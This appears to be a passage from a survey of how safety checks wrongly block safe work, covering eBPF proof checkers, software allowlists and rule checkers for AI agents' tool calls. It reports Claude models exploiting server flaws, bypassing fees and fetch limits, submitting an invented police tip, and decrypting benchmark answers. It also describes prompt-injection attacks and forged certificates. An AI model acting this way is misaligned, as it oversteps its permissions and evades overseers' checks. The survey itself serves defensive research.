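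Some of the 512 programs come from the same project. In a reply on the kernel mailing list, Sun explained that he began with 1,588 compiled files, many of them made from the same source with different compiler settings, and then removed duplicates that the verifier would analyze in the same way. When Cai and colleagues ran all 1,588, the framework got 1,226 accepted, or 77%, so removing duplicates had little effect on the acceptance rate. But Sun found the false rejections by recompiling the code of existing projects, so his sample leaves out programs that developers gave up on before publishing them. The framework might do better or worse on those.

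### The programs that stayed rejected

Sun does not break down the other 109 programs, but his design and error messages suggest some reasons. The framework repairs loose bounds on memory accesses and removes impossible paths, but his rough list of error messages from the whole collection includes "BPF program is too large", and a tighter bound does not necessarily make a program small enough to analyze. Programs that exceeded the verifier's limits were the largest group in the study by Jia and colleagues, so the 79% may overstate how much of the developers' rework the framework would save.

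A safe program also stays rejected if the proof it needs is too long. Sun set a hard limit of 8 megabytes, roughly the size of the largest proof in his test. The kernel needs such a limit because it has to store and check whatever an outside program sends it.

The framework still appears to be outside the standard Linux kernel. Sun posted it in November 2025 as a request for comments. Eight days later Starovoitov (2025), a maintainer of the kernel's BPF code, wrote that his message was "not a review yet" and asked which gaps in the verifier caused the failures. A year later, Cai and colleagues tested the framework by adding Sun's patches to a version of Linux themselves.

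Kernel developers have not agreed on the general idea either. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) is a proposed talk for their October 2026 conference on whether this is a plausible way to check programs and whether anyone could maintain the shared safety policy it needs. That policy would have to include every new kernel function that eBPF programs may call. Until Linux adopts such a framework, a developer whose program is among the 403 still has to rewrite it or run a modified kernel.

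A related design, Proof-Carrying BPF, moves the proof search to compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier, finds where it fails to prove safety, and stores the missing proofs in the program file. This is closer to Necula's scheme, and the machine that loads the program needs no solver. However, the compiler's copy must match the verifier on that machine, which changes between kernel versions.

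### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

Accepting proofs from outside makes the kernel's safety depend on the proof checker. Cai and colleagues tried to prove that the framework's checker was correct and found 13 bugs in it.

One bug made the checker accept steps that used certain rules without checking the equations they contained. In the proofs from Sun's evaluation, 7.2% of the steps went unchecked, as did at least one of the 33 steps in the 800-byte example. That proof is valid, but the checker had not established this.

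Other bugs came from rules that hold in ordinary arithmetic but fail on a computer. For example, multiplying two numbers by the same positive number should not change which is larger. But an 8-bit signed number can only run from −128 to 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. Doubling 64 and 0 therefore gives −128 and 0, which reverses their order. The faulty rule did not account for this, so it could be used to prove a false equation.

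A single false equation is enough to prove anything. Cai and colleagues used this one to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as a refutation of every condition, including plainly true ones. They loaded forged certificates into a kernel with Sun's checker, and it accepted them. An attacker could use such a certificate to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

The attacker would first need privileged access to use the framework. Jia and colleagues note that eBPF is now generally meant to catch programming errors, not to contain malicious users. But the bugs made the checker unsound, so the framework accepted more programs without the guarantee that certificates are supposed to provide.

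Keel is a replacement for the old checker that Cai and colleagues proved correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It accepts only valid refutations, never corrupts memory, and uses time and memory in proportion to the size of its input. On all 1,588 files it gave the same verdict as the old checker, so restoring soundness lost none of the recovered programs. Outside the kernel, it also accepted 16 valid certificates that the old checker had rejected. Overall, Keel was 1.3 times as fast as the old checker.

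The proofs behind Keel took a lot of work. The two largest together run to about 65,000 lines, more than ten times the length of the old checker. Cai and colleagues developed the proofs with two AI tools, Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon. They did not have to trust the tools' reasoning, because Lean checked every proof, just as Keel checks the solver's output. Later additions take less work. Thirteen new rules took 633 lines and required no changes to the checker's C functions.

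Keel's guarantee still depends on the condition that the eBPF verifier gives it. If the verifier describes the program wrongly, a correct proof can certify the wrong statement. The guarantee also requires the C compiler and the mathematical description of the kernel's functions to be correct.

### Work that moves outside the verified code

Limits on what a program may do can also weaken the guarantee, because developers find ways around them. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) argues that this has happened with *helper functions*, which are kernel functions that an eBPF program may call. Helpers give programs access to kernel data and do work that the verifier could not approve if the program did it directly. The verifier checks how a program calls a helper but not the helper's own code.

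Both writes in the 800-byte example are calls to a helper. The 33-step proof shows that the program never requests more space than it has, but it assumes that the helper never writes more than requested. The helper's description is part of the world model, and a bug in the helper makes that model wrong.

Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and developers were adding about 50 every two years. Some are simple, but 34.5% can call at least 500 other kernel functions, directly or indirectly, and one can call 4,845. Jia and colleagues searched the kernel's history for 2021 and 2022 and found 22 fixes for security-related bugs in the verifier and 18 in helpers.

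They also wrote programs that passed the verifier and then did what the verifier is meant to prevent. One crashed the kernel by passing a helper an invalid address inside a larger piece of data that the verifier did not inspect closely. Another made nested calls to a helper that repeats a piece of code, and it ran for 800 seconds while holding a lock that other parts of the kernel needed. The researchers calculated that a more deeply nested version could run for millions of years. A proof that such a program eventually stops would be correct but of no practical use.

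When developers move work into a helper, the program passes verification and the task succeeds, but the certificate covers less of the code that runs. Counts of false rejections don't measure this loss of coverage.

Some helpers would be needed even without the verifier's strictness, since any kernel extension needs some way to reach the kernel's data. The count of 18 bugs also doesn't separate out those in helpers that developers added to get around the verifier's limits. Jia and colleagues propose keeping a smaller set of helpers and letting programs do more of the work themselves, in a safer programming language. Their later system, Rex, does this by replacing the verifier's analysis with checks by the Rust compiler and further checks while the program runs.

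## Allowlists of approved software and commands

Most organizations that control which programs run on their computers keep an *allowlist*, a list of approved items, and block everything else, without trying to prove anything about how a program behaves. Antivirus software usually does the opposite, blocking what it recognizes as harmful and letting the rest run. An allowlist can therefore stop a virus that no antivirus company has seen before, but it also stops harmless new tools.

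### How a list recognizes an item

When someone starts a program, the operating system checks some feature of its file against the allowlist, then runs or blocks the program. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the features most often used for this check.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so a hash rule allows only one version of a file, whatever its name or location. A publisher rule allows any file with a valid digital signature from a named company. A path rule allows everything in a given folder. Rules based on filenames alone are too weak to use, because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common program. A list can also match the text of commands that administrators and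 AI agents type.

| Rule | Does it admit the next version? | What it can wrongly admit |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | No | An old version with a known security flaw, until someone removes its hash |
| Publisher | Yes, unless the publisher changes its signing key | Any other program from that publisher, including old and flawed versions |
| Path | Yes, if it stays in the same folder | Malware that someone manages to save in the folder |
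| Command pattern | Yes, if the command's name stays the same | A harmful option that the pattern also covers |

Fine rules need more upkeep than coarse ones. Suppose a company uses 300 programs from 40 publishers, and each program is updated once a month. With hash rules, someone must approve 3,600 new versions a year, or about 14 every working day. With publisher rules, the list changes only when the company adds a publisher or a publisher changes its key, but it also allows everything else those publishers have signed. Sedgewick and colleagues consider a combination of hashes and signatures the most accurate option in general, but warn that maintaining it can be a significant burden.

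An allowlist of commands can be broad or narrow. The command `find` searches for files, but a rule that approves everything beginning with `find` also approves `find . -delete`, which deletes everything in the current folder. A rule that approves only `find . -name report.txt` prevents this, but it also blocks searches for any other filename.

### What approval establishes

A match on an allowlist shows that someone approved the item, its publisher or its folder. If the safety specification is "only files with these hashes may run", the list is both sound and complete. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a specification that concerns only a file's contents.

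If the specification is "no program may leak or destroy data", the allowlist is only as reliable as the people who approved its items. Even a careful reviewer can't foresee every input, and a tool that can copy a recipe can also copy a customer database.

Approved commands can also break a rule together when neither would break it alone. Suppose a company's customer records must never leave its own computers, and an agent that maintains the company's website may run two kinds of command:

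1. Copy a file from one project folder to another.
2. Upload the folder `public` to the website.

Copying a file leaves it inside the company, and uploading a folder of ordinary web pages is harmless. But if the agent copies `customers.csv` into `public` and then uploads that folder, anyone can download the records. If it uploads the folder before copying the file, the records don't leak until the next upload.

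To block only harmful uploads, a checker would have to track where data goes, as some rule systems for agents do. An administrator who has only an allowlist can prevent them only by removing the copy or upload command, which also blocks every harmless use of that command.

### Where the loss falls

An allowlist refuses whatever nobody has reviewed, so its false rejections fall mainly on things that are new, rare or local.

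Allowlists often block legitimate programs after an update. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that a list may treat a patched program as unknown and stop it from running. This is most troublesome for organizations that install patches quickly or automatically, which is otherwise good security practice. If an organization delays a patch until someone approves it, employees can keep working, but their software still has the flaw that the patch would have fixed.

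Scripts are short programs that another program, an interpreter, reads and runs. Some allowlisting products can't distinguish between scripts, so they can only allow or block a whole scripting language, generally through its interpreter. The administrator must then allow every script in that language or lose all the useful ones.

In-house software has no outside vendor to supply its hashes or sign its files. An organization can sign its own programs, but it has to do so for every release. Some allowlists rely on a reputation service, which rates new files by whether their publisher or source is generally associated with harmless software. A specialist tool with a few dozen users may have no reputation with such a service.

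The value lost depends on how often the work requires new software or commands. A public kiosk that runs only a web browser loses almost nothing. Industrial control systems also tend to run a small, fixed set of programs, which can make the programs easier to list, but wrongly blocking even one might interrupt a plant that has to keep running. Much of the benefit of a phone comes from installing new apps easily, so Sedgewick and colleagues considered allowlisting impractical for many phones. Programmers are an extreme case, because every new build of a program has a hash that nobody has approved.

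Sedgewick and colleagues discuss "false positives" in which a list stops users from running *authorized* software. False rejection, as defined here, is broader because it also covers safe programs that nobody authorized. A company could report almost no false positives while its list refused most of the safe software its employees wanted to use.

### Saving work by trusting more

Administrators can reduce the work of maintaining an allowlist by naming a trusted updater, such as the program that installs patches. Many products support this and automatically approve every file the updater adds or changes, which removes most of the delay for updates. But an attacker who takes over the updater can get malware approved the same way, so the guarantee now depends on the updater as well as the list.

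An AI system can also ask the user about each unlisted program. It can then run safe programs that the list omits, but asking interrupts the user and leaves the decision to someone who may know little about the program and wants to get on with the job.

Most products also have an *audit mode*, which lets unlisted programs run but records them. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend using it to test a list before enforcing it. Audit mode is also the most direct way to measure false rejections. If a company runs its list in audit mode for a month and staff find that 180 of 200 unlisted programs were safe and wanted, enforcement would have blocked those 180. The records wouldn't show how much work depended on them or how many had an approved substitute. Once the company enforces the list, the records become less informative, because people stop trying programs they expect to be blocked.

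### Official guidance and consumer systems

These losses vary by setting, and official guidance reflects that. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend allowlists for high-risk computers where security matters more than unrestricted use. For ordinary centrally managed office computers, they advise weighing the benefit against the possible harm to the organization's work. They consider allowlists generally infeasible for home and small-office computers because nobody manages them centrally. Larger organizations need dedicated staff to maintain the list.

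The guide also describes a typical problem in which users discover the allowlisting software and disable it, and notes that many products run in a stealth mode to prevent this. The guide is good evidence about which problems to expect, but not about their size, because it gives no rates for blocked software, requests for help or users who disable the software.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, includes allowlisting, which it calls application control, among its "Essential Eight" security measures. The November 2023 version of its maturity model has three levels of application control. Level one applies only to workstations, and only to their user profiles and temporary folders, where downloaded malware often lands. Level two adds internet-facing servers and the workstations' other folders, and requires a review of the rules at least once a year.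 Level three adds the remaining servers and also covers drivers, the programs that operate hardware.

An organization can start where an unapproved program is most suspicious and accept more disruption later. Level two also requires a blocklist of legitimate programs that attackers can use to get around an allowlist, so under this model, approval of a program doesn't prove that every use of it is safe.

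Microsoft has brought similar restrictions to home computers, where there is no administrator to approve exceptions. Windows in S mode runs only apps from Microsoft's store. A person who needs even one safe program from elsewhere has to leave S mode, which removes the restriction for every program, and Microsoft provides no way to switch back to S mode.

Smart App Control, which Microsoft introduced in Windows 11 in 2022, is less strict. It runs a program if Microsoft's online service predicts that the program is safe. When the service can't make a confident prediction, Windows runs the program only if it has a valid signature. During an initial evaluation period, Windows observes how the computer is used and turns the feature off if it would interfere too often. This spares programmers and others with unusual software most false rejections, but leaves them without the protection.

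### Agents with approved commands and websites

An AI agent that works through a command line often solves a problem by writing a new script and running it. If the allowlist contains only exact commands, the agent must stop, find a substitute or wait for a person to approve the script. Approving the script interpreter instead lets any script run, as Franco and Gershenson point out. Approving a test command has the same weakness if the agent can edit the tests, because it can put any code in them.

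For agents that browse the web, the list can be of websites. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes two days of informal tests with Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic. Before Claude Code fetches a page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist. In September 2026, this check blocked Reddit, the BBC, The Economist and The Verge before Claude Code had sent them any request. Anthropic doesn't publish its criteria for blocking sites.

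An allowlist would normally refuse far more sites than a blocklist, which admits every site that isn't on it. But this blocklist still shut out major news sources, and because it checks only the hostname, it refuses every page on a blocked site. Saxton also found pages that failed for other reasons. CNN's server refused Claude but sent a normal page in response to an ordinary request, and Booking.com's firewall returned a test meant to keep out bots. Counting every failed fetch as a refusal by the blocklist would therefore overstate its effect. The tests were too small to show how often either kind of refusal happens.

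A list of websites also certifies very little about what an agent does on them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude models on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
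- using URL shorteners to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a model that sent an invented tip to a police department through its online form. An allowlist that included the department's website would have let the model open the form. A more specific rule could let the model read pages but block all forms. That would have stopped the tip, but it would also stop every legitimate booking, order and search that uses a form. The rule might still have missed another case, in which Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

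URL shorteners, which provide short addresses that redirect to longer ones, create a different gap. If a checker examines only the address the agent requests, approving the shortener approves every page it can redirect to. The checker can close this gap by examining each redirect too.

### When the list of websites is empty

After finding these cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which has the same effect as an empty allowlist of websites.

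Anthropic's earlier response to such problems was narrower. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore ends a task unnecessarily, but evaluations that raise no alarm continue. The suspension affects every evaluation that used the live internet, however the model behaves.

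Rijo explains that some of the evaluations Anthropic reviewed had live access on purpose, so that the company could grade Claude on real-world tasks. These evaluations can't run with live access during the suspension. Anthropic also loses evidence about the behavior that worried it, because it can't observe how a model treats real websites if the model has no access to them.

A stored copy of web pages could replace live access for some purposes. One is BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers leak onto the public web, where a model can find them while searching. In some cases the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers. A stored copy might even improve this kind of test, because researchers could remove the leaked answers first. But a stored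 copy of a police website would show much less about what a model does when a real officer will read the form.

None of this evidence measures how much useful behavior is lost. To separate the loss due to safety from the loss due to certification, we would need to know at least the share of runs in which Claude misbehaved. Rijo notes that the October report gives neither that share nor the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed.

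In a separate evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of the 43 runs. Turning off internet access for all 43 would also have removed it from the 34 runs (79%) without such actions.

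The 79% share doesn't measure how much of the evaluation's value the institute would have lost. The target was inside a simulated network, so many runs may not have needed the internet, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. The share also can't be applied to ordinary web tasks, because this test asked the model to attack a system and ran with the model's cyber safeguards off.

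Anthropic plans to keep the suspension in place until it has confirmed that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. According to Rijo, the company said in its October report that the tools had blocked every case described there. Restoring internet access will bring back less useful work if the tools also block many harmless requests, and replaying known misbehavior can't measure how many they block.

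## Language-model agents whose tool calls are checked against rules

A checker that examines each tool call can consider what the agent is about to send, where the information came from and what happened earlier in the session, which a list of approved websites cannot do.

### How a checker intercepts a call

A language model only requests a tool call, and the surrounding software carries it out. A checker between the two can stop a request before it has any effect. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe one called FORGE, which works as follows:

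1. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each one to the earlier ones that may have influenced it.
2. When the agent requests an action, FORGE holds the request and collects the facts about it: the tool, its arguments, the user's identity and the linked events.
3. It applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language that always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts.
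4. If a rule forbids the action, FORGE blocks it and tells the agent why. If no rule forbids it and one allows it, the action runs. If neither kind of rule applies, a preset default decides.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's document, and the document contains a planted instruction to email internal data to an outside address, an attack called *prompt injection*. If the agent obeys, the links lead from the email back to both the untrusted document and a sensitive file. FORGE blocks the email because one of its rules forbids sending outsiders any email with that combination. It would allow an email based only on a public document.

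Rules can also depend on a company's records. *LEANGUARD* (2026), another checker of this kind, can forbid a correctly formed call depending on what the agent has shown the customer or whether it has already tried the operation. The checker uses the recorded history as evidence, so the agent doesn't have to supply a proof, unlike the travel agent in Ciliberto and colleagues' example.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through it and no link between an output and its sources is missing. Nobody can tell which messages a model used, so FORGE links each output to everything in the model's context. An email that did not use a supplier's document still counts as influenced by it if the document was in the context, so FORGE wrongly rejects some actions.

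### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control reduces the history to labels on data. Data gets a label when it enters the system, such as "untrusted" for a web page or "secret" for a bank balance. Anything derived from the data inherits the label, so a summary of a secret file and an untrusted page is both secret and untrusted. Sensitive tools reject inputs with the wrong labels.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, give an example of a legitimate task that this forbids. A user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. Under the strict rule, this happens:

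1. The agent fetches the page, which gets the label "untrusted" because an attacker might have altered it.
2. The agent extracts the account number, which inherits the label.
3. It asks the payment tool to send $50 to that account.
4. The payment tool refuses, because one of its inputs is untrusted.

The label records only where the number came from, so the payment is refused whether the page is genuine or forged. The refusal is correct if the safety specification is "no payment may depend on untrusted data", but it is a false rejection if the specification is "money may go only to people the user means to pay" and the page is genuine. The user could get around the refusal by copying the number from the page into the request, where it would count as trusted, but a forged page would then be just as dangerous.

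*Endorsement* means deliberately relabeling untrusted data as trusted. This carries little risk when, for example, an agent sorts an email into one of four fixed categories and puts the category in its reply. The email's author can influence only which of the four words appears, which is at most two bits of information. Endorsing an account number is riskier because an attacker could supply any account.

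Labels must also follow every route by which data can affect an action. CaMeL, an earlier design, changes a variable's label only on the branch of a program that actually runs. Garby and colleagues show that a program can therefore reveal whether a balance exceeds a threshold by skipping a step. Their language for writing agents, LLMbda, blocks such programs. They give a computer-checked proof that secrets in LLMbda can't influence public results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Endorsing data as trusted doesn't weaken this protection.

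### Sixteen banking tasks

CaMeL and Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda, both separate planning from reading. One model writes a program for the task before it sees any outside data. Another reads the outside data but can't call tools.

Randori first tests its program on a simulated bank, where all data can safely be treated as trusted, and fixes any mistakes there. If it fixed them during the real run, error messages containing untrusted data would make the whole program untrusted. The planner may write endorsements into the program, but it does so before it could read any planted instructions.

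The researchers tested both agents on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The agents attempted every task three times, for 48 runs each. The table shows results without attacks.

| Agent | Model | Label checks | Runs completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 (66.7%) | 43–90% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | On | 18 (37.5%) | 11–64% |
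| Randori | GPT-5.2 | On | 36 (75.0%) | 56–94% |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | On | 36 (75.0%) | 55–95% |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | On | 30 (62.5%) | 38–87% |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | On | 31 (64.6%) | 43–87% |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | On | 26 (54.2%) | 31–78% |

Turning on CaMeL's checks reduced its successes from 32 to 18 with GPT-5.2 and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. These runs contained no attacks, so if "safe" means harmless to the user, most of this loss comes from requiring actions to be certified as safe.

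The intervals are wide because there were only 16 different tasks. Those for Randori and the checked CaMeL overlap slightly, although comparing the agents task by task would be more precise. There is fairly good evidence that CaMeL's checks reduce performance, since the drop was large with both models, but only weak evidence that Randori does better than the unchecked CaMeL.

Endorsement explains only part of Randori's advantage over the checked CaMeL. Three of the tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, which is impossible without endorsement. Removing endorsement could therefore have reduced the number of completed runs by up to nine, but the number fell by six with one model and five with the other, because two of these tasks are hard even with endorsement. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 13 more runs than the checked CaMeL, and still completed eight more without endorsement.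 Some of the remaining difference may come from the rules, since Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's.

With endorsement allowed, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Both occurred in a task that told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish this attack from the legitimate task, so rules based on them can stop it only by blocking every payment based on a file.

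Even with its checks off, CaMeL resisted nearly every attack. With GPT-5.2, one attack succeeded in 240 completed runs. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the plan never includes the tool call that the attacker needs, so separating planning from reading is usually enough to stop the attack. On this test, the label checks kept CaMeL from completing many harmless tasks and prevented very few attacks. They might prevent more if the attacker studied the agent's remaining weaknesses.

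*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system with a similar loss on harmless tasks. The system builds the rules into the type system of the programming language the agent writes in. According to Garby and colleagues, it completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 tasks in the chat program Slack with the rules off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

### How labels spread through a long task

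Labels accumulate as a task goes on, a problem known as *label creep*. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in teams of agents without running any language models. Each task was a set of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. An agent that made a sensitive call got a permanent "high-sensitivity" label, which spread to any agent it sent information to.

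They measured the loss as

number of calls that introduce the label or run under it ÷ total number of calls.

How the agents are connected affects how far the label spreads. In a star, a central agent relays every message. Once it relays a sensitive result, it also carries the label and can spread it to agents that never needed that result. In a mesh, all agents can contact each other directly, so no intermediary picks up the label.

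Gregory and colleagues compared each layout with an ideal one that had exactly the direct links a task needed. With five agents and one sensitive call, indirect layouts fell further behind the ideal as tasks lengthened from 4 calls to 20. When 4 of the 20 calls were sensitive, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal layout, the hierarchy about 4 more, and the ring about 3 more. The mesh did as well as the ideal layout.

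Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each agent has its own memory. But every link between agents needs monitoring, and a mesh of 5 agents has 10 links, while a mesh of 20 has 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents, such as a dedicated banking agent, reduced the loss in every layout.

No layout can prevent the loss entirely. A call that needs a sensitive result must run under that result's label, and the agent that receives the result keeps the label during later, unrelated work. With 4 sensitive calls out of 20, the loss is at least 20% by definition. However, a labeled call may still be allowed; for example, an agent that holds secret data can usually read another file. The measure therefore counts the calls at risk of refusal, which could be far more than the number refused.

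Reducing the loss further requires removing labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and removes the labels from the rest. With one small model as the agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and had a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. Because the estimates can be wrong, a checker that relies on them is no longer sound.

### Checking the argument instead of the whole context

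A rule that applies to a particular action, instead of everything the agent has read, can be less strict without relying on guesses. Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches by running both sets of rules in FORGE. The strict rules come from FIDES, a label-based design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), and forbid any consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted content. Under the narrower rules, whether a call is allowed depends on whether the user requested its effect and whether its target comes from an acceptable source.

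The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, attempted each of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks and 949 attacked ones five times. In every configuration below, it received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defense added to the reminder | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Allowlist of tools, chosen by a language model for each task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
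| Narrower rules | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| Strict label rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strict rules left the agent about 50 percentage points below the baseline, while the narrower ones left it 21 points below and gave almost the same protection.

How much useful behavior is lost depends largely on how often the work involves acting on other people's data. FIDES treats even the names of Slack channels as untrusted, so a harmless request to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages depends on untrusted data. In AgentDojo, the rules that Yu and colleagues compiled from written policies lowered scores on harmless Slack tasks by 76 points. Scores fell by 8.3 points in banking and 5.0 in travel, but both of these drops could be due to chance, since there were only 16 banking tasks and 20 travel tasks.

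### What agents do after a refusal

Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 episodes on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks to test how well agents recover from refusals. They ran two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with no verifier, with a verifier that had only general instructions, and with one that also had the written policy. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions.

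In the shop, GPT-OSS-20B's verifier intercepted 94% of the proposals that broke the rules. Agents seldom completed a task after an intervention, and the added planning and checking at least doubled the number of tokens. But the agents had completed almost no tasks safely even without a verifier:

| Model and tasks | All successes, no verifier | Safe successes, no verifier | All successes, verifier with policy | Safe successes, verifier with policy |
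|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier therefore didn't reduce safe work. It also failed to turn many unsafe successes into safe ones.

If the verifier refused three proposals in a row, the last one ran anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, one of which succeeded, so it can't explain the roughly 72 of 345 shop episodes that GPT-OSS-20B completed with a violation when the verifier had the policy. Either the verifier accepted those violations, or the audit counted some proposals that the verifier had blocked. Either way, the 94% figure is hard to interpret.

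Some recovery figures also come from very few cases. GPT-OSS-20B completed 8 of 25 airline tasks and none of 3 shop tasks after refusals on safety grounds. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the study's main finding as "Very Low" and found no independent replication. The study is useful evidence that small models recover badly from refusals, but it can't show how much useful behavior a proof checker would block.

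Stronger models recovered much better from refused calls. Palumbo and colleagues turned the policies of a similar airline and shop into Datalog rules and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With FORGE enforcing the rules, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the shop. The gains came from the tasks in which FORGE refused at least one call, where success rose by 31 points in the airline and 8 in the shop. Gemini's airline score, however, fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

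They also tested a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health problems. The rules required an agent to register before it read official drug labels. FORGE blocked 40 unregistered requests over 15 runs. The agents then registered and tried again, and all 15 final answers were correct. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains how blocking tool calls can raise the success rate. In these tests, a task succeeds if the records end up in the right state. A forbidden change can put them in the wrong state without causing an error, so blocking it can let the task succeed. According to the paper, blocking helps only if the checker can tell from the recorded state whether a call breaks the rule, the tool would otherwise allow the violation, and the tasks lead agents to commit it.

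A checker can also guide the agent to a permitted call instead of just refusing. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which does this while the model writes the call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

The difference between these results and the large losses on AgentDojo probably comes from the tasks. An airline's agent that skips a step can usually go back and do it, but an agent that must pay the account shown on a website has no permitted alternative under strict labels, however capable it is.

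### How often rules fire on harmless runs

Researchers can also estimate false rejections by applying rules to recordings of past runs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data out.

On AgentDojo recordings of GPT-4o, the rules fired in 70.1% of successful attacks but also in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22% to 38%). The rate for harmless runs was 79.2% in banking and 11.1% in travel. These figures count runs in which a rule would have blocked something, so they don't measure how many tasks would have failed.

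AgentDojo inflates the rate because the user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything later, so every payment breaks the rule. In τ-bench, the source of Sah and colleagues' tasks, 52.5% of recordings contained an approval before the agent changed any records, so the same rules would probably fire less often there.

A more specific rule caused fewer false alarms but caught a smaller share of successful attacks. The general payment rule fired in 11 of 25 harmless banking runs and caught 79.2% of successful attacks. A rule that fired only if the recipient had never appeared in the user's account data fired in 6 of the harmless runs and caught 70.0% of successful attacks.

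But an attacker can exploit the exception for known recipients. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account record, which made the attacker's account appear familiar in 94% of the runs that the specific rule had flagged. They fixed this by trusting an account only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then never worked, and the number of false alarms stayed the same.

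Rules can also block a safe action because something harmless changed while the agent was working. Suppose an agent reads that a saved copy of a database has passed validation and prepares to put it into use. Meanwhile, someone adds an audit note, which changes the record's version number. A checker that requires the version number to be unchanged will block the agent, even though the copy is still valid.

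*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on tool calls in a real database with 1,600 scripted harmless changes. Comparing version numbers blocked 80% of the actions, and blocking after any change anywhere in the system stopped all of them. Checking the conditions that made each action safe blocked none. This check also prevented every unsafe action that broke one of those conditions, but missed all five additional hazards that the conditions didn't cover.

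## Proving each action safe against a model of the world

Whoever writes rules for tool calls must work out in advance which conditions make each call safe, and any forgotten condition can let a hazard through. Proof-Carrying Contracts, the design Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026, moves most of that work to the agent. The parties write down only what must stay true, and the agent must prove that each call will keep it true.

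### From a contract to a statement to prove

Every call goes through a program called the Airlock:

1. The parties agree on a condition, C, that must hold at every moment, such as "total commitments are at most 2,000 euros".
2. Each tool comes with a model, D, of everything that may happen while it runs. The model includes changes that the tool doesn't cause, such as a hotel canceling an earlier booking.
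3. When the agent requests a call, the Airlock combines C, D and the records that the agent can see into a mathematical statement.
4. The agent, or a separate prover working for it, writes a proof of that statement in Lean.
5. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

Let s be the state before the call and i the call's input, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that the system may pass through state s′ during the call. The agent must prove two things about every state s that satisfies C and fits the records it can see:

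- at least one s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′)
- every such s′ satisfies C

The requirement on every s′ covers the states during the call as well as the final one, so a payment that exceeds the budget for a minute before a refund arrives doesn't pass. At least one s′ must also exist. Otherwise, if the model described no outcomes for a call, "every outcome is safe" would be true automatically, and the agent could run the call without any guarantee.

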